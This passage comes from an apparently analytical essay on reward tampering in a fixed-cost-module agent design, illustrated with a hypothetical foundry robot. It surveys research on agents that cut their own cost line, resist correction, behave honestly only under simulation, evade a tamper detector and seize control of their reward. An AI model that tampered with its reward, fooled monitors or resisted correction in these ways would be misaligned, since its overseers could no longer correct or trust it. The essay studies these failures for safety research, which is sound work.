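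"Private" means that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A real cost module also draws power and gives off heat. In passages Byrnes collects, LeCun suggests drives that would register excessive power consumption, low energy reserves and dangerous heat. The module could therefore affect the quantities it measures.

Suppose the foundry robot's module contains a large network for recognising people in pain that uses a tenth of the robot's power. Disconnecting it would make the battery last longer, which is a gain even by the robot's present cost, so scoring the future with the present cost wouldn't remove the incentive to disconnect it. A TI-considering robot would at least weigh the saving against the harm its altered self might do to people. A TI-ignoring robot would count the saving and expect to go on treating people exactly as before, so even a tiny saving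 could be enough. The TI-ignoring agent is therefore the more dangerous one here, although it behaved best in the grid.

Omohundro described a similar case, in which an agent deletes parts of its utility function to save storage, and thought it was probably unlikely. It may be more likely in a battery-powered robot whose cost module contains large networks.

People and other machines may also be able to inspect the module. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice treats it badly because she foresees that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her afterward. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that breaking a promise would greatly reduce its utility, Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would do better even by its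 old utility function. A reputation for honesty might also make the promise believable, but Miller and colleagues argue that it won't always be enough, especially when others know that the AI can change its goals.

They expect this incentive to be absent in an AI so powerful that it needn't care how others treat it, and strongest among many closely matched competitors. The argument also requires that others can at least partly observe the utility function. One attraction of LeCun's design is that engineers can read the cost module, but this also gives the agent a possible reason to change it.

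"Uninformative" means that the agent can learn nothing from the reward function about how the world will develop. This is the easiest assumption for a frozen module to meet, because the module receives no updates containing information about the user. It might still contain useful facts. For instance, a heat threshold set at the factory is evidence of the temperature at which the legs fail. This gives the robot a reason to read the module, which it can do without changing it. Everitt and colleagues worry more about an agent that changes its reward function to learn from the user's reaction. For example, a robot might loosen a cover to find out how soon a technician comes. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, since they plan as if their later selves won't observe the changed settings.

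"State-based" means that the reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on the reward settings in place then. The distinction is clear in a causal diagram, where the state and the settings are separate nodes. But Everitt and colleagues also suggest that, for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be the physical state of the entire universe. The cost module is part of the universe, so a cost that responds to physical objects may respond to what happens to the module.

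The intrinsic cost could itself discourage tampering. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says it would measure damage to the agent, and cutting into the module might count as damage. But LeCun also proposes drives for curiosity and for actions with an observable impact, and an agent could satisfy both by opening its own casing for the first time.

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the reward function's settings, Θₜ, include both the drives and the weights that LeCun's trained configurator gives them. These settings can therefore change even if nobody touches the module, and if the robot's actions can affect how the configurator sets the weights, the path behind Claim 1 exists again.

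### The price of protecting a goal

An agent that protects its objective also protects any mistakes in it, as the TI-considering agent does when it avoids the user. In a similar example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this reasoning to human oversight. It argues that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. The argument works for an agent that can affect the enforcement and takes its consequences into account, but not for every agent with the same goal. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the correction would never change what it does, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

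LeCun's requirement creates a related problem even if the agent does not resist, because his bar on external modifications, taken literally, also stops the designers from modifying the module. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the pain-recognising network fails on workers who wear face shields. The fault will be permanent unless engineers can replace the module, but if they can, a robot that protects its objective may have reason to avoid them. The first version of a module would probably need repairs, since LeCun grants that the design problem is unsolved.

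Experiments with simple learning algorithms show the same conflict between accepting correction and avoiding damage. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four algorithms in two small grids. In the first grid, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it has trouble reaching its goal. The ideal agent would leave the switch alone and refuse the whisky.

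None of the four algorithms learned both to leave the switch alone and to avoid the whisky. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if the supervisor or the whisky imposed it. An algorithm that accounts for such interference will try to avoid it from either source.

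The two grids involve changes to actions, not to reward functions, but Everitt and colleagues cite the work as a sign that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some forms of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering. Langlois and Everitt add that a designer can sometimes get both behaviours by choosing which kinds of interference the algorithm treats as part of the world. The designer has to make that choice in advance for each kind, which may be hard if the robot will meet new kinds of interference.

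Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which the agent can do a task in a simulation or for real. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either setting. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. The agent gets a reward of 3 for exploiting the flaw for real, 2 for doing the real task honestly, and −3 if the task is aborted. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw for real. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure may be preferable because it shows the overseer that the reward function is wrong.

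Choosing between present and future objectives is also a problem when the changing objective belongs to a person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now and would score his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he would score each further exposure at +100. An AI that serves Bob's preferences as they are at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that serves his initial preferences will leave him alone, which seems right, but it will also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one.

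Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Each either encourages undesirable influence on those preferences or makes the AI so cautious that in many cases it does nothing. They also show that the mathematics may not be enough to determine which preferences are legitimate, because the same formal structure can describe one situation where the influence looks undesirable and another where it looks desirable. This difficulty does not arise in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the user is assumed to want diamonds.

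### Learning the objective instead of guarding it

Everitt and colleagues offer another remedy, in which the agent plans for corrections to its objective without gaining from steering them. Both versions they describe rely on a distinction that *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws between incentives for control and incentives for information. In that paper's example of an activity tracker, an incentive to influence someone's physical activity is for control, while an incentive to influence the tracker's step count or firmware is for information.

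A direct learning agent tries to maximise the user's intended reward function, which it treats as an unknown fact. What the user says and does is evidence about that function. The agent can't tamper with the intended function because nothing it does affects what that function is. According to Claim 4, under assumptions similar to the earlier three, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative.

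In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that each unwanted object counts as −1. The expected value is (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for gathering the rocks and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for gathering the diamond. If the agent first asks the user, it can gather whichever kind the user wants, for an expected value of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Forging a request for rocks would leave the expected value at 0, since the agent would know that the forgery wasn't evidence. An agent that trusts the user therefore visits the user as soon as possible.

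This works only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words and actions relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't hold for data that the agent has corrupted. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

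A programmer trying to build a direct learning agent can also easily build a different agent by mistake. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent is TI-ignoring if it forms its best guess from the data so far and then uses that guess to score every imagined future. A direct learning agent has to score each imagined future using what it would learn in that future.

The other version uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function in the real world. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Changing the real settings wouldn't change the hypothetical ones. By Claim 5, under the original three assumptions,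 the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

This spares the designer from specifying how evidence relates to the user's wishes, provided the agent can learn what causes users to update the reward function and those causes work the same way in the actual world as they would under the safe policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. For example, if the foundry robot spills molten metal, an engineer might respond by raising the cost of spills. If the robot had stood still, as the safe policy required, there would have been no spill and perhaps no correction.

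Both versions can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent an incentive to gather information, which it might do by forcefully interrogating the user. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* finds much the same structure in a separately developed account of reward learning. In both accounts, a learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the agent can't affect which objective results. The agent might still speed up such a process in ways the user would dislike.

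Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with the TI-ignoring one. The agent would learn its objective from the user but ignore the possibility of someone changing the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. Under this proposal, a designer who wanted a fixed component could fix the procedure for learning the objective and leave the user a way to replace it. This differs considerably from LeCun's module, which fixes the drives.

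### Goals that training may produce

All five claims concern what would be worthwhile for an agent that maximises the stated objective. Everitt and colleagues say they focus "solely on outer alignment", which means giving the training process the right objective. They leave aside the problem that a trained model may itself search for ways to achieve a different objective from the one used to train it.

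*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a trained AI with a bear that people teach to do a trick by handing it fish. The bear has to perform the trick to get the fish only as long as it can't take the fish itself. Similarly, an AI might have no chance to tamper with its reward during training but later reinterpret its past rewards as the product of a particular mechanism. Its behaviour could then change sharply when it gets an opportunity to control that mechanism.

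LeCun's planner is less exposed to this than a network shaped only by training, because it uses an explicit cost each time it plans. But the robot's configurator and Mode-1 policy are trained networks, and Claims 1 to 5 would not cover a goal that either acquired in training.

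## How a planner with a fixed cost would judge a plan to tamper

The foundry robot chooses its actions by adding up costs, so we can score a plan to tamper the same way. LeCun doesn't do this in his description of the planner, and neither the theorems nor Claims 1 to 5 address his design specifically. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, and the conclusions are inferences from his equations.

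### Scoring the future with today's module

A robot might consider a plan to cut the line that carries its cost module's output to the planner. While the planner is searching, the cut is only a predicted event. The world model predicts a severed line and, a few steps later, an overheated leg. The cost module running now scores those predicted states, and its line is intact. It gives the state with the overheated leg a high cost, and nothing the robot does in the predicted future can change that score.

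This is current-objective evaluation, and the design includes it by default. The one-subscript remedy that Everitt and colleagues describe requires a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined states, and the cost module is one. This is the strongest argument that the module keeps control, though it differs from LeCun's. The protection comes from the planner consulting the module before acting, and has little to do with immutability. A module in ordinary memory would be just as safe from this planner, which would gain nothing by overwriting it.

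The argument covers only the states that the module scores directly. LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run. That could mean keeping the world in states that the module would score low, or keeping the module's output low. When a predicted state goes straight into the module, the planner aims for the first of these. For more distant states, it relies on the critic, which learns from the module's output.

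### What the critic learns from

The critic's training data come from the short-term memory, where the intrinsic cost module stores triplets, each consisting of a time, a state and the cost of that state. In the simplest training scheme that LeCun gives, the system retrieves an old state s and the cost on record for a later time, then adjusts the critic to shrink

(recorded later cost − TC(s))².

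The critic is therefore trained to predict a number in a record. While everything works, that number is high exactly when the legs burn, so a critic that forecasts damage behaves the same as one that forecasts readings. The two behave differently when a line breaks. If the memory is downstream of the break, it stores a cost of 0 next to a state in which a leg is burning. A critic trained on enough of these records will correctly forecast a reading of 0 for a robot with a severed line and a burning leg.

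The design judges the future in two ways. The module scores the near steps by the objective the robot has now, while the critic estimates whatever reading the robot will have later, which is future-objective evaluation. LeCun notes that his planner differs from classical optimal control in that "the world model and the cost function are learned". For the cost function, this is true of the critic's share of the total but not of the intrinsic cost, which isn't learned.

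### A five-step example

Suppose that carrying castings honestly costs 2 a step. Cutting the output line costs 3 in the step when it happens, because the robot has to stop and open its casing. After that the robot suffers real damage worth 6 a step, which the severed line records as 0. Over five steps, the two plans score as follows:

| What scores the plan | Honest work | Cutting the line | Choice |
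|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed module for all five steps | 10 | 27 | Works |
| Readings alone | 10 | 3 | Cuts |
| Fixed module for two steps, then the critic | 10 | 9 | Cuts |

The fixed module counts all the damage, so cutting the line costs 3 + 4 × 6 = 27. The readings contain only the initial 3. In the mixed case, the module scores the first two steps at 3 + 6, and a critic that has learned to predict the readings forecasts 0 for the other three, for a total of 9. Honest work gets 2 + 2 from the module and a forecast of 6 from the critic, for a total of 10. The robot in the last row therefore cuts the line, even though its planner uses a cost module that nobody has altered.

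In this example, the module would have to score three steps itself to prevent the cut, and it would have to score more over longer periods. If it scores the first h steps out of N, cutting the line totals 6h − 3 and honest work totals 2N. Over fifty steps, the module would have to score eighteen for honest work to have the lower total. A critic that predicts further ahead is more useful, but it also lengthens the part of the future that the module never scores, so more damage goes unrecorded.

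The example uses the critic once, at the end of the simulated stretch. Read literally, the formula C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) adds a forecast at every step, which can make tampering more likely to win. Suppose the module scores all five steps and each forecast is the sum of the readings left in those five steps. Honest work then scores 10 from the module and 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 from the critic, for a total of 30. Cutting the line scores 27 from the module and nothing from the critic, so it wins even though the module scores every step. If each forecast covers only the next reading, honest work scores at most 20 and wins. LeCun allows for both kinds of forecast.

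### What the critic must have learned

A critic would need unusual experience to produce this result. If its training records included no severed line, every record of hot legs would show high costs, so it would most likely forecast 6 a step for the damaged robot and give the plan the same 27 as the module does. To forecast 0, it must have trained on records from a time when the line failed, perhaps because a connector worked loose or technicians unplugged the module for a week. Its input must also distinguish a severed line from an intact one, and the memory must record a dead line as a cost of 0. If the memory recorded nothing in such cases, or took its reading from inside the module, the critic would have no basis for forecasting 0.

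The design also has a safeguard that may be accidental. According to LeCun, the memory can hold imagined states as well as perceived ones, along with the costs the module gives them. If a working module scores an imagined robot with a severed line and a burning leg, the memory records a cost of 6. A critic that minimises squared error forecasts the average of the recorded costs for similar states. In the five-step example, the planner prefers cutting the line only if the critic forecasts a cost below 1/3 for each of the last three steps, which requires more than 17 out of every 18 records to be zeros. The safeguard is weaker over very long periods, when the planner would prefer cutting the line if more than two-thirds of the records were zeros.

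An engineer could strengthen the safeguard by rerunning the working module on the stored states and training the critic on the new scores instead of the recorded ones. This would take more computation, but it would stop the critic from learning that a severed line means a low cost. It would not help if the stored states were wrong.

The planner also has to find the plan to cut the cable. A search that makes small adjustments to an existing plan may never find it, because the cost changes abruptly when the cable is cut, and the costs of plans that stay away from the cable don't reflect that change. LeCun notes that sudden jumps in cost may call for other methods, such as tree search, which tries separate actions in turn and could well find the cut. But when a search compares thousands of plans, the one with the lowest total cost is likely to be one whose cost the critic has underestimated.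 The critic's errors can therefore mislead the planner even if the critic has learned nothing about cables.

### A planner that foresees losing its evaluator

Although the robot plans again after every few actions, each search treats the sequence as if the present planner would choose every action in it. In the terms of the causal analysis, this makes the planner TI-ignoring. The present search doesn't take into account that, after the cut, the module's line would deliver 0 for every plan, leaving only the critic to guide the next search.

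Whether this matters depends on what causes the damage of 6 a step. If the same line also runs a cooling pump, the damage is physical, and the world model can predict it regardless of who chooses the later actions. But the damage might come from careless choices the robot would make without a working module, which a TI-ignoring planner wouldn't foresee. It would expect to go on carrying castings at 2 a step, so even with the module scoring all five steps, the cut would cost 3 + 4 × 2 = 11. The planner would still reject the cut, but by a margin of 1 instead of 17. If the robot could cut the line while resting, at a cost of 1, the total would be 9 and the planner would choose the cut.

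A planner that predicted its own later choices would assign the lower-cost cut a total cost of 1 + 4 × 6 = 25 and leave the line alone. This TI-considering agent has to simulate its later searches. Everitt and colleagues point out that TI-ignoring agents can be simpler because they skip that step.

This kind of foresight doesn't protect against a critic that has learned to predict readings. The planner would predict the damage correctly, but the critic would score the damaged states at 0, so the original cut would again total 9. A designer who wanted both protections would have to build them separately.

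### Why experience favours the reading

The critic could learn either the reading or the condition behind it, which is one case of a more general problem. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives a simple example. Someone wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button when an apricot appears there. As long as the observer is never mistaken, an agent that learns to get the button pressed also learns to put out the apricot.

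In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never separate the reward message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward.

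The agent can explain its experience in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit all the past data. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model in the same way, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. The agent now has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

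The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that could tell the models apart are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
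6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Cohen doesn't regard these assumptions as certain. He has designed an agent that violates the second, and he thinks a chess program would violate the third. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a program that judges the game, so the chess program would never test the more complex one. Where the assumptions do hold, people would probably not survive if someone deployed a reinforcement-learning agent that was advanced enough, Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder.

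### Objections to the argument

Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up by another writer dispute the idea that an agent wants reward. As the hosts of Hear This Idea summarise the objection, training uses reward to select agents, but the selected agents need not know about it, just as dogs can be bred for skill at a task without ever learning about the breeding. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. His reply is convincing for agents that must work out their task as they go, but much less so for a system trained to do one narrow job. He accepts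 that such a system might never reason about reward.

The hosts also point to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about doing so. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected human evolution much. A training algorithm with a world model can test behaviour in situations that have never occurred, and correct it much sooner. If Cohen is right, the comparison with evolution offers little reassurance about an agent with a good world model, the kind LeCun wants to build.

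Another objection is that the agent could change a value in its own memory much more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen agrees that it might change the value, but people could notice and shut the agent down, so an agent that cared about the distant future would still have to secure the computer.

One of the hosts suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen points out that the message would have to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. The proximal model would then become "whatever the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is only slightly more complicated. He thinks designers might add enough of these complications to make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and he would like someone to study whether this is feasible.

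A short planning horizon is a more definite safeguard, since experiments and takeovers both take time to benefit the agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call reward hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave" and then design an agent that is an exception. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. By the time it could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

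The algorithm is far too demanding for any real computer to run, and Cohen concedes in the interview that the agent might still manipulate the operator inside the room. He also warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. Still, the idea suggests a trade-off for the foundry robot. With a short plan and no critic, the robot would have little time to benefit from tampering, but it couldn't prepare at noon for an empty battery at four.

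Cohen's argument does not apply to the intrinsic cost module, because the planner can apply the cost function to any state it imagines and so doesn't have to infer its goal from a signal. The critic is in much the same position as Cohen's agent. "Cost is high when the legs burn" and "cost is high when the legs burn and the line is intact" both fit every record from normal operation, and a record made while the line is broken would favour the second. The critic can't run experiments, but the planner can, and the curiosity drive that LeCun suggests might lead it to try. The critic does have one advantage over Cohen's agent. A working module gives a high cost to an imagined robot with burning legs even if its line is severed, and records of such scores count against the second hypothesis.

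### False information about the world

A working cost module, an accurate critic and a careful planner can all fail if the information they receive about the state of the world is false. Ring and Orseau studied this problem using what they call a delusion box. As Hibbard describes it, each of the agent's actions includes a small program that can rewrite what the agent observes next, so the agent can make itself appear successful.

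Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent earns an average reward of 0.6 a step without the box and could earn 1 with it. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p a step. Not using it gives at most 0.6p + (1 − p), since the agent might earn as much as 1 a step if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and the agent can raise p by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would also use the box, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not do so consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

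Hibbard's own solution is to base utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't mislead him about them, because it changes his model of a make-believe world and not of the real one. An agent built this way would gain nothing from observations it knew to be false. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

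The foundry robot already has much of this protection because the module scores the predicted state, not the sensor reading. Putting ice around a sensor does not lower the cost if the world model predicts that the leg will still be hot. But the module has to recognise a hot leg in a representation that other parts of the robot have learned. Hibbard faces the same difficulty because the designer has to define utility before the agent has a model. He suggests supplying descriptions, images or other specifications for the agent to match to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking.

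Everitt and colleagues analyse falsified inputs in Claims 6 to 9. Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to falsify the inputs to its reward function. In their example, an agent sees only four tiles of a grid and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. An agent has less reason to do this if it needs the same observations to find its way. The foundry robot's planner and cost module both depend on the perception module, so falsified inputs would often mislead both.

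The remedy in Claim 7 is mainly theoretical. If some fixed policy reliably does the job, a reward function that takes the full history of observations and actions as input can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues admit that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

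Claims 8 and 9 concern rewards computed from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. Suppose the robot's world model represents a 90 per cent chance that a leg is cool as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A module that takes the first number as the chance of a cool leg would then read 10 per cent instead of 90, although nobody had altered the module or the leg.

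Under Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with a fixed reward function and a predictive model that can change may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The foundry robot has this combination of fixed reward and changeable model. If its reward function were adjustable, the robot could accept a new model and change the function to match, but a hard-wired function rules that out. Fixing the cost could therefore give the robot a reason to resist improvements to its world model, which would be a serious drawback because the design depends on that model continuing to learn.

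By Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no such goal under the same conditions. The planner described here appears to be TI-ignoring, so it would probably let engineers retrain the world model, but it would also do nothing to keep the module's inputs meaningful. The manufacturer could train the world model, fit the module to it and then freeze both, but the robot would then stop learning. Otherwise, someone would have to check after each round of training that the module still read the world correctly, and replace it if it didn't.

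Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the function scores wrongly, as does the robot that makes films with odd textures to get a low cost from a frozen network. The robot could know that it was watching a film and still receive a low cost, so it need not deceive itself.

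### Going round the module

The trained configurator can change what the fixed module contributes, without altering the module, by changing the weights on the drives. This can reverse the result of the five-step example even if the module scores every step. Suppose all the damage after the cut registers on one drive and the costs of honest work come from others. If the configurator reduces that drive's weight to a quarter, the damage counts as 1.5 a step instead of 6. Cutting the line then costs 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9, while honest work costs 10.

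LeCun includes the weights because a robot with many drives needs a way to concentrate on one task at a time. The danger depends on how engineers train the configurator. If they reward it for a low weighted total, it can most easily succeed by turning the weights down, which causes another form of the collapse that freezing the module was meant to prevent. To avoid this, they could judge the configurator on the unweighted costs. They could also set a minimum weight for drives such as pain and heat, since the cost equations don't include one.

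The configurator also sets the weights of the critic's components, some of which may have little to do with the fixed drives. LeCun suggests that an agent could watch experts, infer their apparent objective, and store it as part of the critic. The planner adds this learned objective to the same total as the costs for heat and pain, so the objective could override both if the configurator gave it enough weight.

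The configurator also affects the module's inputs. It adjusts the perception module to extract only the small part of the scene that is relevant to the current task. When the robot is carrying castings, that might be the floor, the load and the furnace. If the resulting state leaves out a person standing behind the robot, the drive concerned with human pain can't respond to that person, and this can happen without any part of the robot aiming for it.

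In Mode-1, the fast policy chooses actions without using the cost module. It learned its actions from full planning, so it also copies the planner's mistakes. If the critic once predicted a low cost for cutting the line, the policy could learn to cut it and keep doing so after engineers had corrected the critic. The policy can also supply the starting point for full planning, and a search that makes only small adjustments may then settle on a plan close to the one the policy learned.

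Fast actions could make up a large part of the robot's behaviour. According to LeCun, the robot has one world model and can plan only one complex task at a time, but several policy modules can run at once. While the planner plans a route to the furnace, these modules might steady the load and move the free arm.

A policy can also learn by copying a human expert, with no planning at any stage. A robot trained on recordings of technicians servicing cost modules might learn to pull out the connector as the first step of a routine job. It could then disconnect its own cost module without the planner having scored the action.

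## Experiments that gave agents a way to change their own reward

Since 2016, researchers have built test worlds in which an agent can either do its task or interfere with whatever measures its success. The results show what different kinds of agents do when given this opportunity, but not how often an agent would come across one on its own, because the experimenters supplied it each time.

An agent can come to tamper with its reward through exploration or planning. An agent that explores tampers by chance, gets a high reward and does it again. An agent that plans uses a model of the world to predict that tampering will bring a high reward, so it can succeed on its first attempt. Engineers have a fair chance of noticing tampering found by exploration, because the agent has to repeat it many times in training to learn it. Planned tampering might not appear until the agent is deployed. LeCun's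 robot plans, although its trained parts could also learn habits from experience.

### Planners that saw the tile coming

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents browser demonstrations of agents based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. In one, the agent searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. The maze also contains a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the software allows, about 10¹⁶.

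The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser normally until the blue tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. After reaching it, the agent does nothing useful, because every action brings the maximum reward. The agent goes to the tile before it has ever stepped on it, so it must be acting on a prediction of what the tile does.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended this demonstration to four kinds of blue tile, in grids from 7 to 20 squares wide. One kind replaced the reward signal, as before. Another rewrote the reward function so that every state earned the maximum reward. A third replaced the observations so that the agent seemed to be surrounded by gold. The last rewrote the function that produces the observations, with much the same effect. The planner used all four, so it engaged in both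 function tampering and input tampering.

Planners with little computing power sometimes missed the chance to change their reward, but those that looked far enough ahead took it consistently. Majha and colleagues do not report rates. The result is close to inevitable, because these planners add up the reward they expect to receive, even if a different mechanism will be producing it by then. This is future-objective evaluation, and Aslanides remarks that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for such an agent. A planner that scored the same futures with its present reward function would have had no reason to step on the tile that rewrites the function, but neither demonstration includes such a planner.

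### A reward stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no separate channel for rewards. A program records each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. The program sets each new value by moving one of the blocks, called the offset block. If the agent pushes the offset block, it corrupts only the next reading, whereas pushing the other block, called the base block, corrupts every reading from then on.

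An agent might also bump into a block by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order. They recommend measuring how much corruption occurs and comparing it with how much a baseline agent causes.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a range of agents in this world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The task was to gather small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the program wrote.

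| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

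The standard agent went directly to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. It had no world model to plan with, so it found this behaviour by exploration during a day of training on 80 parallel simulations. The figures are averages of only two training runs per agent, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points between runs.

The detector was a neural network that recognised tampering, penalised the agent for it and ended the episode. It worked well on a standard agent that had trained without it, ending 98 per cent of its episodes early. An agent that trained with the detector in place learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. A tamper alarm on the foundry robot's cost module could fail in the same way if the robot kept learning with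 the alarm in use.

### Asking about a different action

The approval agents receive a supervisor's rating of each action instead of a reward. The rating is supposed to reflect the action's long-term consequences, so the agent tries only to get the best rating for its current action. In these experiments, the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and it was not designed to rate tampering lower.

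These agents mostly gathered apples and didn't go looking for opportunities to tamper. But when going after an apple brought them close to a block, they picked the block up and moved it to improve the rating they read.

Decoupled approval addresses the remaining incentive. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

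Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose "collect the apple" and "push the block". The supervisor rates these 1 and 0, and pushing the block adds 10 to the displayed rating. An ordinary approval agent reads a rating of 1 when it collects the apple and 10 when it pushes the block, so it learns to push. A decoupled agent pushes the block half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so questions about collecting get an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6 and questions about pushing get 0 + 5 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so the agent still learns to collect the apple.

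The proof works the same way. If k is the action the agent asks about, the rating it reads is

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ is the supervisor's true rating and c is the corruption in the state s′ that follows the action the agent actually took. Since the agent chose k separately, c adds nothing on average to the direction in which training pushes the policy.

This requires the corruption to shift every rating equally. If the agent could make the display always show the same value, the ratings would carry no information, and no algorithm could learn the task from them.

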